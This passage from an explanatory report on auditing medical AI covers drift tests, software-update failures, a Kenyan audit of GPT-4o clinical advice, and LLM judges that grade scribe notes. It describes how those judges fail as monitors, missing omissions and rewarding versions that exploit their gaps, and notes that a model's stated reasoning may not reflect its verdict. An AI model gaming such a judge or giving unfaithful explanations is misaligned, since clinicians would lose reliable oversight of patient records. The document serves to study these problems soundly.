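| Patients living alone | 300 | 500 | 300 |
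| Their readmission rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone else's readmission rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Readmissions predicted | 95 | 125 | 95 |
| Actual readmissions | 95 | 125 | 65 |

A test on the inputs would raise an alarm when more patients live alone, even though the predictions are still exactly right. The same test would find nothing after the home visits begin, when the model predicts nearly 50% more readmissions than actually occur. Monitoring the outputs would also miss this error. A fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so its flag rate and confidence don't change, and the error shows up only in the outcomes.

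An alarm about inputs isn't always false, though. The hip fracture detector did badly on deformed or diseased bones, so a hospital that began to see more such bones would get more errors even if nothing about fractures had changed. The hospital can't tell from an input test alone whether an alarm is false. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their covariate test assumes a stable link between inputs and disease, which usually nobody can verify without labels.

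Label shift mostly damages calibration. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may predict risks that are too low at a hospital where 20% do. They also describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their predicted probabilities had drifted from the observed rates. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which depends on ranking alone, would have missed the drift.

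### A test with a known rate of false alarms

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop relying on sporadic manual checks and use tests with explicit error rates. One of the simplest they describe is the permutation test, which needs no labels when applied to inputs or outputs. A hospital could use it, for example, to test whether the scores from its pneumothorax reader have changed since launch.

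1. Take 400 scores from the launch period and 400 from this month, and measure the gap between them. If the averages are 0.12 and 0.15, the gap is 0.03.
2. Pool the 800 scores, shuffle them into two random groups of 400, and measure the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. The results show how large a gap chance alone tends to produce.
4. Count the shuffles with a gap of at least 0.03. If there are 12, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012.
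5. Compare the p-value with a limit chosen in advance, usually 0.05. Since 0.012 is lower, conclude that the scores have changed.

It is safer to add one to both numbers in step 4, giving 13/1,001, because the simpler formula can produce a p-value of zero. The test also assumes that the cases are independent. If some patients have had five X-rays each, the hospital should shuffle patients instead of scans.

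After an alarm, the hospital can spend its labels on a second test, which asks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance set in advance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points of sensitivity. The software found 180 of 200 pneumothoraces at launch (90%) and has found 160 of 200 since (80%). The test statistic is

(0.90 − 0.80 − 0.05) / √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 1.41.

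This is below 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. So although measured sensitivity has fallen by 10 points, the hospital can't yet conclude that the true fall exceeds 5.

Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for demonstrating sustained performance, but their version can't demonstrate it. The software passes unless the data show a decline, so a hospital with very few labels will nearly always pass its software. A cautious hospital could instead assume that sensitivity has dropped by more than 5 percentage points until the data rule that out. This standard is demanding. With 200 cases in each period, software that started at 90% sensitivity would only just pass even if its measured sensitivity hadn't changed.

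To learn more from each label, the paper suggests choosing cases where the model is least certain, because errors tend to cluster there. The error rate in such a sample isn't comparable with the rate in a random one, because the hospital has deliberately picked hard cases. Dolin and colleagues cite specialised methods that choose cases this way and keep the test valid.

Concept drift may never set off an input alarm, so label collection shouldn't wait for one. The scheduled audit has to go ahead even if no alarm has gone off.

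#### Testing every week

Even if nothing has changed, each test at the 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs one test a week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), assuming the tests are independent. With ten such monitors, it should expect 26 false alarms a year, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The crudest remedy is to divide the limit by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% at most, but makes real changes harder to detect. For 52 tests, the limit becomes about 0.00096. A thousand shuffles are then too few, because the smallest p-value they can produce is 1/1,001, which is above the limit.

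For hospitals with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest two less strict methods, SAFFRON and e-BH. Both control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. SAFFRON uses up part of an error allowance with each test and restores some of it after an alarm, so monitoring can continue indefinitely. e-BH evaluates a batch of monitors and works even if they tend to move together, as flag rates and confidence scores do. It uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. With ten monitors and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, a single alarm requires an e-value of 100, while two alarms in the same batch require only 50 each. A hospital with three or four monitors can probably just divide the limit among them.

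Slow changes call for a running total. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's 10,000 chest X-rays arrive over six months, or about 385 a week, and the flag rate rises from 6.7% to 7.7%. Chance alone moves the weekly rate by about 1.3 points (one standard deviation), so an ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm at three standard deviations, would usually miss the change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up each week's excess over the baseline after subtracting a small allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

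new total = max(0, old total + this week's rate − baseline − allowance).

With an allowance of 0.5 points and an alarm at 6.4, the chart would take about 13 weeks on average to detect the rise and give a false alarm roughly once in seven years. Thirteen weeks is slow, but only half the time between audits.

### Three changes and the signals that showed them

The flag rate revealed the mammography fault. Researchers had run the AI on stored mammograms from 55,916 visits to a Scottish screening service. At the maker's preset threshold, it would have recalled 48% of the women overall. After the maker set a new threshold for the site, the monthly recall rate tripled, from between 8% and 13% on the old mammography software to between 24% and 39% on the new. The Royal College of Radiologists merges these two results when it describes a tripling to nearly 50%.

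The researchers found the cause because they had plotted the AI's recall rate separately for each machine. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and each showed a jump at its own upgrade. A single line for the whole service would have shown a gradual rise instead of four sharp jumps. The human first reader's recall rate stayed below 10% throughout, so a surge in real disease is an unlikely explanation. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI's overall recall rate fell to 13%, still more than double the first reader's 5.4%.

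Threshold problems of this kind still occur. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data that required a new threshold.

The department discovered that an update had changed the lung-nodule tool's counts and measurements when it ran the old and new versions on the same scans. Monitoring the flag rate might have missed the change, because an average can stay the same when some measurements rise and others fall. Testing the inputs would also have missed it, because the scans hadn't changed. A small fixed set of old scans is enough to repeat the comparison after every update.

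Changes in measurement matter because doctors judge a nodule partly by whether it is growing. If a new software version measures diameters 10% larger, volumes come out 33% larger (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), and a stable nodule appears to have grown. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, a systematic review, found that measured volumes differ between software packages and between versions of the same package. Several international societies therefore advise using the same version throughout a patient's follow-up. *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, a European recommendation, calls for the same segmentation software at each scan. Switching to another company's product carries a similar risk. In *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*, volume differences between tools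 led to different scores on Lung-RADS, a scale that guides follow-up, in 38% of cases.

Software updates are common enough to need a standing procedure. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had undergone a software update. Under their template, the hospital monitors local performance after every version change and restricts, rolls back or suspends the tool if performance falls below a limit the hospital set in advance. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the template in practice.

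The Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score shows that many standard signals can stay flat while positive predictive value falls. The score ranks more than five million patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of the model to patients from each December between 2016 and 2020, then checked whether they had been admitted or had died by the following March. Among the 10% with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which added an estimated 18,288 false positives.

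| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 9.99% | 9.99% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.87% | 89.87% |
| Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The flag rate couldn't change, because the score is a percentile and the flag always covers the top tenth of patients. The AUC was also stable, but patients were hospitalized or died less often. Positive predictive value equals sensitivity times the outcome rate, divided by the share flagged. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level of 48.4%, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to 48.4% × 2.97% / 9.99%, or 14.4%. So the model was identifying high-risk patients about as well as before, though Kolla and colleagues found that its predicted probabilities no longer matched outcomes in the highest-risk groups.

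There was no significant decline before the pandemic. Some of the later "false positives" may have been patients who were ill enough for hospital but stayed away. If so, the model assessed their health correctly, and its only error was predicting that they would go to hospital.

An input test would have raised an alarm in 2020, when telehealth, clinic visits and hospital stays all shifted, but it would have done little to identify the cause. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, its performance declined just as much. A simple count of admissions and deaths would have been more useful, despite arriving three months late.

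### Agreement between models as a check on one scan

All these signals describe groups of cases, so a radiologist cannot use them to decide whether to doubt the model's result on a particular scan. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from "hard failure", in which a single odd input, such as an unreadable image, leads to a confident wrong answer. The model's own confidence is little help in detecting such failures, and many commercial products report only yes or no without it.

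Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model works around this problem by comparing the product's result with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues trained five neural networks on 18,370 public head CT scans to detect bleeding inside the skull (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Each network classifies the new scan as showing a bleed or not, and the system counts how many agree with the product. If the product reports a bleed, agreement from all five raises confidence, three or four leave it unchanged, and two or fewer lower it. If the product reports no bleed, confidence rises when all five agree and falls only when all five disagree.

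The researchers tested the system on 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. They monitored an FDA-cleared product and an open-source model. These results are for the FDA-cleared product.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 9% of scans when all five models agreed with it and on 35% of the rest, so agreement helps indicate whether a result is correct.

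The 138 unanimous errors are the worrying part. The paper reports them as 4% of all scans, but they are also 23% of the product's 592 errors. In 117 of them, the product and all five models missed a bleed. (The paper's counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of only 60%.) Most of the unanimous errors involved extremely subtle bleeds, or features such as calcium deposits and tumours that can look like blood. Radiologists most need a warning on these scans, but the system would have indicated that the product's result was reliable.

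Fang and colleagues then estimated what would happen if radiologists looked more closely at every scan with lowered confidence. They resampled the data to match the share of bleeds in different hospital settings.

| Share of scans with a bleed | Product says bleed: relative gain in accuracy | Product says bleed: needless reviews | Product says no bleed: relative gain in accuracy | Product says no bleed: needless reviews |
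|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The system works best as a check on positive results where bleeds are rare. The 38% gain is relative to a low starting point, since fewer than half of the product's positive results are correct at that prevalence. For negative results, the researchers see a net benefit only where 30% of scans show a bleed. They weigh a needless second look about as heavily as a corrected error. A missed brain bleed is far worse than a few wasted minutes, so a hospital could reasonably accept more reviews than the researchers would.

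The gains are also an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error in the scans they review. No radiologist used the flags. The researchers seem to have chosen the confidence thresholds using the same scans they report results on, which would make the system look better than it is.

To do something similar for another disease, a hospital would need labelled scans to train the extra models. Performance levelled off after about 10,000 scans and with four or five models. Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, though they haven't tested this.

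The extra models are most useful if they make different mistakes from the product, so they should be trained on different data. Fang and colleagues couldn't find out whether the FDA-cleared product had been trained on the same public scans as their five models. Models trained on the same scans may agree only because they have the same gaps, so a hospital should ask its supplier what data the product was trained on.

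## Auditing language-model tools that write notes or give advice

A hospital can count the mistakes of a tool that detects pneumothorax because each X-ray either shows one or doesn't. Free text can't be checked this way, because two clinicians can write quite different but acceptable notes of the same consultation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) says of a paragraph of medical advice that "there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with".

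A recording or transcript of the consultation is a better reference for auditing AI notes than the clinician's own note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This is a strict test, since good notes leave some things out on purpose. Still, an auditor who scores AI notes against clinicians' notes will blame the AI for some of the clinicians' errors and miss any errors that both share.

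The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a draft note. They could not get a version number for any of the scribes, so they could only date the notes. Without version numbers, a hospital can't tell whether this quarter's better result comes from a new model or from simpler consultations. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in the Google-led framework *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that users also adapt their prompts as they gain experience, so test questions written before launch gradually stop resembling real use.

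### Following an error from the output to the patient

A wrong sentence in a draft harms nobody if the clinician deletes it, so Sebin and Karaman Sebin distinguish between what the model produced, what the clinician did with it, and what happened to the patient. An audit can examine these in the same order.

1. Draw a random sample of encounters. For each one, keep the recording or other source material, the model's first output, the final record, and the date and version.
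2. Have trained clinicians list what the output added, altered or left out, and grade each error on a written scale. Fox and colleagues use three grades: critical (it could plausibly change treatment or safety), supporting (it makes the record worse but changes nothing that follows) and peripheral. A second clinician should grade part of the sample without seeing the first one's grades.
3. Compare the first output with the final record to see which errors survived.
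4. For each serious error that survived, check later visits, prescriptions and incident reports, and contact the patient if necessary.

Separate questions about an AI's advice work better than one overall score. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, at first scored its AI's advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). On a scale like that, it is unclear how to score advice that is excellent except for one dangerous dose.

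### The Kenyan audit and trial

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete audit of this kind, done later at Penda's clinics. Most of the clinics' staff are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. They could press a button in the patient's record to send their notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. They did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

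The researchers drew a random sample of about 1,500 encounters, balanced by age, and recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to review them. The doctors attended a half-day workshop and then scored 30 practice records, which four physicians had already scored by consensus. All the doctors passed, although they could pass with up to half of their answers differing slightly from the consensus. A second doctor independently reviewed 10% of the cases.

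| Stage | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,469 | 100% |
| Advice included an actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation appeared, fully or partly, in the final record | 67 | 4.6% |
| Follow-up found harm to the patient | 0 | 0% |

The 95% interval for the 7.8% rate is 6.5% to 9.3%. A clinic that reviewed only 300 encounters and found the same rate would have an interval of about 5% to 11%.

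Nearly half the harmful recommendations concerned unsuitable medication. Invented or inaccurate content was less common, at 3.4% of encounters, and sometimes came from misread abbreviations. For example, the model read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

The zero in the last row is somewhat reassuring, but by the rule of thumb for events that haven't occurred, none in 67 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%. Penda's staff looked for harm in follow-up records and incident reports, so they could have missed a patient who got worse and went elsewhere. Penda also didn't advertise for reviewers until four months after the last of these consultations, which was too late to correct most patients' treatment.

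There was a safety concern with the clinicians' first notes in 547 encounters (37%), far more often than with the AI's advice. The advice led clinicians to remove the risk fully in 67 of these encounters and partly in another 51. The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118, which its results contradict. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%).

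That comparison is less reliable than it looks. One reviewer had marked ten of the 37 cases rated as major concerns, and when the team re-examined all 37, many turned out to be judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow an endorsement by doing nothing, but following good advice means changing the plan.

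The audit had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether patients did better or worse with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial the team ran to find out. Between April and July 2025, the team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a new version of the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The new version ran automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The team counted a treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

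Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, the value for no effect. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without it.

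The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Its result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. An independent panel linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in events that rare could take more than 100,000 patients.

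| | Audit | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Version | On request | Automatic, with colour signals |
| Comparison | None | Similar clinicians without the tool |
| Can show | How often advice was harmful and whether clinicians used it | The tool's net effect on patients |
| Cannot show | Whether patients were better off overall | How often individual recommendations were harmful |

The two findings are compatible even if the versions were equally good. In the audit, harmful advice reached the record in about 46 of every 1,000 encounters, and the tool reduced an existing risk in about 80. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of each determined whether treatment succeeded. The tool would then cause about two treatment failures per 1,000 patients and prevent about four. A net reduction of two failures is well within the trial's interval and too small for the trial to detect. A hospital with results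 like these should keep auditing, because a neutral or slightly positive average can include patients whom the tool harmed.

As part of the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 42 (4.2%) as somewhat or clearly unsafe. The lower rate doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 7.8%, because the panel used a different scale and saw only the alerts that the model classified as most serious.

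### Why missed facts are harder to audit than invented ones

An auditor can check an invented fact by looking for its source. In the audit of the three scribes, two of the products documented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Any reader who knows the consultation was by phone can spot that error. The scribes also made an error of omission. A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the resulting advice without the diagnosis. The note reads well, and nothing in it shows that the diagnosis is missing.

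*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about tools that summarise long records. Many of these tools link each claim to its source document so that a clinician can check it, but the links don't reveal facts missing from the summary. The search step may have failed to find the relevant document, or the model may have received it and left the fact out. The only complete check is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. All eight clinicians the lead author interviewed raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked.

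Omissions are probably common. In a pilot on 62 patient charts, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians scored 84% of the AI's summaries highly for accuracy but 45% negatively for leaving out pertinent information. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review by doctors that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. These two rates aren't directly comparable because, as Fox and colleagues make clear, the first is a share of transcript sentences and the second a share of note sentences. Transcripts tend to be longer than notes, so the gap between the number of omissions and the number of hallucinations may be even wider.

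Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in earlier audits of AI notes, but only 23% in the audit of the three scribes. That audit used a strict panel of language models, which rejected any suspected error it could defensibly explain away. The panel upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses. It is hard to prove that a missing fact belonged in the note, so a strict reviewer will tend to undercount omissions.

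Clinicians' corrections are a weak substitute for an audit because clinicians miss many errors and differ in how often they correct notes. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot. However, in an experiment with planted errors, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK GPs who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. If the number of edits falls, the notes may have improved or clinicians may be reading them less carefully.

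The most practical way to catch omissions is for the reviewer to list the important facts before looking at the AI's output. Researchers who evaluate summaries call such facts "nuggets". For a consultation about chest pain, the list might include the patient's aspirin allergy, the planned ECG and the instruction to seek emergency care if the pain returns. The reviewer then marks whether the note contains each item, instead of judging in general whether anything is missing.

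### Using a second language model as a judge

Clinicians can't review every output. One supplier's scribe drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Many teams therefore use a second language model, often called a judge, to grade the first one's output against written criteria.

Judges are much better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones. Fox and colleagues, who run such a judge in production, tested eight simple designs on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Telling the judges to look for omissions, or asking them eight times, helped little.

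Making the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. If 150 of a hospital's 1,000 notes had a serious omission, this method would flag about 55 of them and miss the other 95. It would also flag about 53 of the 850 sound notes. The real figures could be worse, because thresholds set on the researchers' test notes didn't carry over to the commercial scribes' notes.

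A hospital therefore has to calibrate any judge against clinicians before relying on its scores. Several clinicians should grade the same outputs without seeing the judge's grades or one another's. Overall agreement is a misleading summary, as a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues shows. In it, two judges each review 100 notes, five of which are unsafe.

| | Unsafe notes caught | Unsafe notes missed | False alarms | Agreement with clinicians |
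|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Judge B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 95% |

Judge A is useless, yet it agrees with the clinicians as often as Judge B does. Similarly, in a real evaluation of a paediatric tool, judges that had to give a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A judge's written explanation can't replace calibration either, because a model's stated reasoning may not be good evidence of how it reached its verdict.

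After calibration, clinicians should keep reviewing random samples of both the outputs the judge accepts and those it rejects. In the example of 1,000 notes, the judge accepts about 892, of which 95 (11%) have a serious omission. A random sample of 100 accepted notes would include about 11 of these, so even a small sample is informative. Missed pneumothoraces are much harder to find this way because they are much rarer than omissions in notes. As with flagged X-rays, reviewing only the rejected notes would find none of the 95. Reviewing the notes on which a second judge disagrees with the first would find some of them, but not those that both judges accept.

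The hospital should also regularly run the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. If the judge's verdicts on these cases change, the judge has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the underlying model. If the verdicts stay the same while clinicians find more errors in new notes, the more likely cause is a change in the scribe or the mix of patients. The hospital still needs the random samples, because fixed cases can't show how accurately the judge grades notes about new kinds of patients.

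The judge model's instructions matter as much as its version. Fox and colleagues had one model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, and it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. An auditor can therefore conclude little from a supplier's error rate without the exact instruction used to produce it.

#### When the judge can block an output

A judge that only produces scores for a monthly report can mislead the hospital, but it doesn't directly change any patient's care. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that once the judge can block a draft or choose between drafts, it becomes part of the treatment that the hospital is testing. A false alarm may then keep sound advice from a clinician. Clinicians don't see the blocked outputs and can't complain about them, so the hospital has to store these outputs and include them in its random samples.

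Blocking can also select for errors the judge misses. Suppose a scribe often omits the instruction to return if chest pain recurs, and the judge has no criterion for follow-up advice. If the hospital keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, the omission may persist or become more common while the scores improve. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced judge-rated unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

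They recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used during development, with clinicians grading the outputs without knowing which version produced them. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if the judge fails, since switching it off may remove a safeguard that staff rely on. These proposals are sensible but largely untested. Even basic calibration is often missing. A review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges found that 13 had no validation by human experts.

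### When the clinician and the model make the same mistake

Human review is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer catches the model's errors. In some of the most serious cases in the Kenyan audit, the model endorsed the clinician's mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often this happens before they adopt a tool. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model gets the same information, and reviewers compare both with a reference standard. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases.

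| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5% of cases, about 2.1 times as many, so their errors overlap more than chance would predict.

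Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if the shared error rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, a limit of 0.86% here. The 95% interval for the observed rate is 0.9% to 2.5%, which starts just above that limit, so this tool fails. If the interval included the limit, the hospital would have to review more cases or restrict the tool's use. They also recommend a separate, tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

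The limit is probably too strict to use as a rule. Some cases are hard for everyone, so some overlap in errors is almost inevitable. The rejected model was still right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong, compared with about 88 if their errors had been independent. A hospital might reasonably want that help, provided the 60 errors made only by the model didn't mislead its clinicians. The test also needs a very large sample. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

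The table of four outcomes is useful even without the limit, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of the clinicians' errors they catch. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases. The clinician and the model have to answer separately, since either may copy the other. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

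## Using explanation methods to find what a model relies on

Comparing the pneumothorax model's outputs with the correct diagnoses would not have revealed its reliance on chest drains unless someone had thought to label the drains. Explanation methods can draw attention to features that nobody had thought of, but the auditor still has to test whether the model relies on them.

### From a suspicion to a finding

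An explanation-based audit has six steps.

1. Collect cases. Include correct outputs as well as errors, since a shortcut often leads to the right answer.
2. Run an explanation method on them.
3. Have clinicians name the features that the explanations point to, without knowing what the model's output was.
4. Write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "a chest drain raises the pneumothorax score".
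5. Alter that feature and, as far as possible, nothing else.
6. Run the altered cases through the model and measure how much the output changes.

An auditor who stops after step 4 has only a plausible, untested explanation. Suppose an auditor takes 200 X-rays that show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and digitally pastes a drain into each. Pasting anything into an image might affect the model's output, so the auditor also makes a control copy of each X-ray with a plain strip of the same size and brightness as the drain.

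| 200 hypothetical X-rays | Control copy flagged | Control copy not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drain copy flagged | 4 | 42 |
| Drain copy not flagged | 2 | 152 |

The model flags 46 of the drain copies (23%) and six of the control copies (3%), a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error for paired data like these is

√(42 + 2 − (42 − 2)² / 200) / 200 = 6/200, or 3 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 26 points. The drain itself is raising the score. Because the test compares each X-ray with a copy of itself, differences between patients can't explain the result. They might partly explain why the real model did better on X-rays with drains, since those patients may have had larger and more obvious pneumothoraces.

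Steps 5 and 6 require only the ability to submit images and see the outputs. Step 2 often requires much more access, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for help with it.

| Method | What it produces | Access needed | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each variable, pixel or region | Sometimes only the ability to run altered inputs; many versions use the model's internals | Influential variables; objects in one part of an image | Colour, brightness and texture |
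| Counterfactual images | Altered scans that change the model's answer | The model's weights, and time to train an image generator | Features nobody thought to list | Rare features, and changes too subtle for people to see |
| Concept methods | A ranking of named concepts | The model's internal activity and gradients | Features spread across an image | Position, and anything not on the list |
| Sparse autoencoders | Separate features found in the model's internal activity | That internal activity, for many images | Features nobody has labelled | Whether a feature affects the answer, unless someone tests it |

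### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who worked together. Suppose a model predicts hospital admission from two inputs, and a patient has arrived by ambulance and is breathing fast.

| What the model is given | Predicted risk of admission |
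|---|---|
| Neither input | 30% |
| Arrival by ambulance only | 50% |
| Fast breathing only | 40% |
| Both inputs | 80% |

If ambulance arrival is added first, it raises the predicted risk from 30% to 50%, or 20 percentage points. If it is added second, it raises the predicted risk from 40% to 80%, or 40 points. Its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. Fast breathing adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, for an average of 20. The two values sum to 50 points, which equals the rise from 30% to 80%.

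With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which the inputs could become known. Twenty inputs already give about a million combinations of known and unknown values, so software such as SHAP, the most widely used package, either samples the combinations or uses faster methods designed for particular kinds of model. It also replaces each "unknown" input, usually with values from other patients. This can produce combinations of values that no real patient could have, and the scores then depend partly on the model's output for those combinations.

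The 30 points for the ambulance describe how the model uses that information, but they don't show that travelling by ambulance makes anyone need a bed, or that the model is right to use it.

Heat maps on images work well for an object in one place, such as a side marker in the corner of an X-ray, but badly when the important feature covers the whole image. A heat map that highlights a mole doesn't show whether the model is responding to its colour, border or size.

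An auditor can't learn much by averaging thousands of heat maps, because a shortcut that appears in only some of the images may vanish in the average. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) instead sort images into groups with similar patterns. For each image, they compare the audited model's heat map with those of two other models: one trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and a reference model trained for the original task on balanced data. Regions where the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's, after allowing for the reference model's, suggest a shortcut. Error rates varied between the groups, so an auditor could use the groups to decide which images to inspect first. The method can locate a shortcut that involves a suspected attribute, but the auditor has to name the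 attribute and train two extra models first.

### Counterfactual images: the audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is a thorough explanation-based audit of five image classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were phone apps for the public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were two academic classifiers, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and a smaller copy of a competition winner.

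For each program, the team trained an image generator to redraw a photograph so that it looked real, resembled the original, and received whatever score the team chose. The generator made two versions of each lesion, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Any difference between the two was something the program might have relied on. Comparing the versions with each other, instead of with the original photograph, helps avoid mistaking the generator's artifacts for features the program relied on. The team also changed the training method, because earlier generators of this kind sometimes altered features that had no effect on the score.

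Two dermatologists independently compared the pairs without knowing which program was involved or which version it had classified as malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, and the team turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs. The team used 100 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying skin scope, and 92 ordinary photographs.
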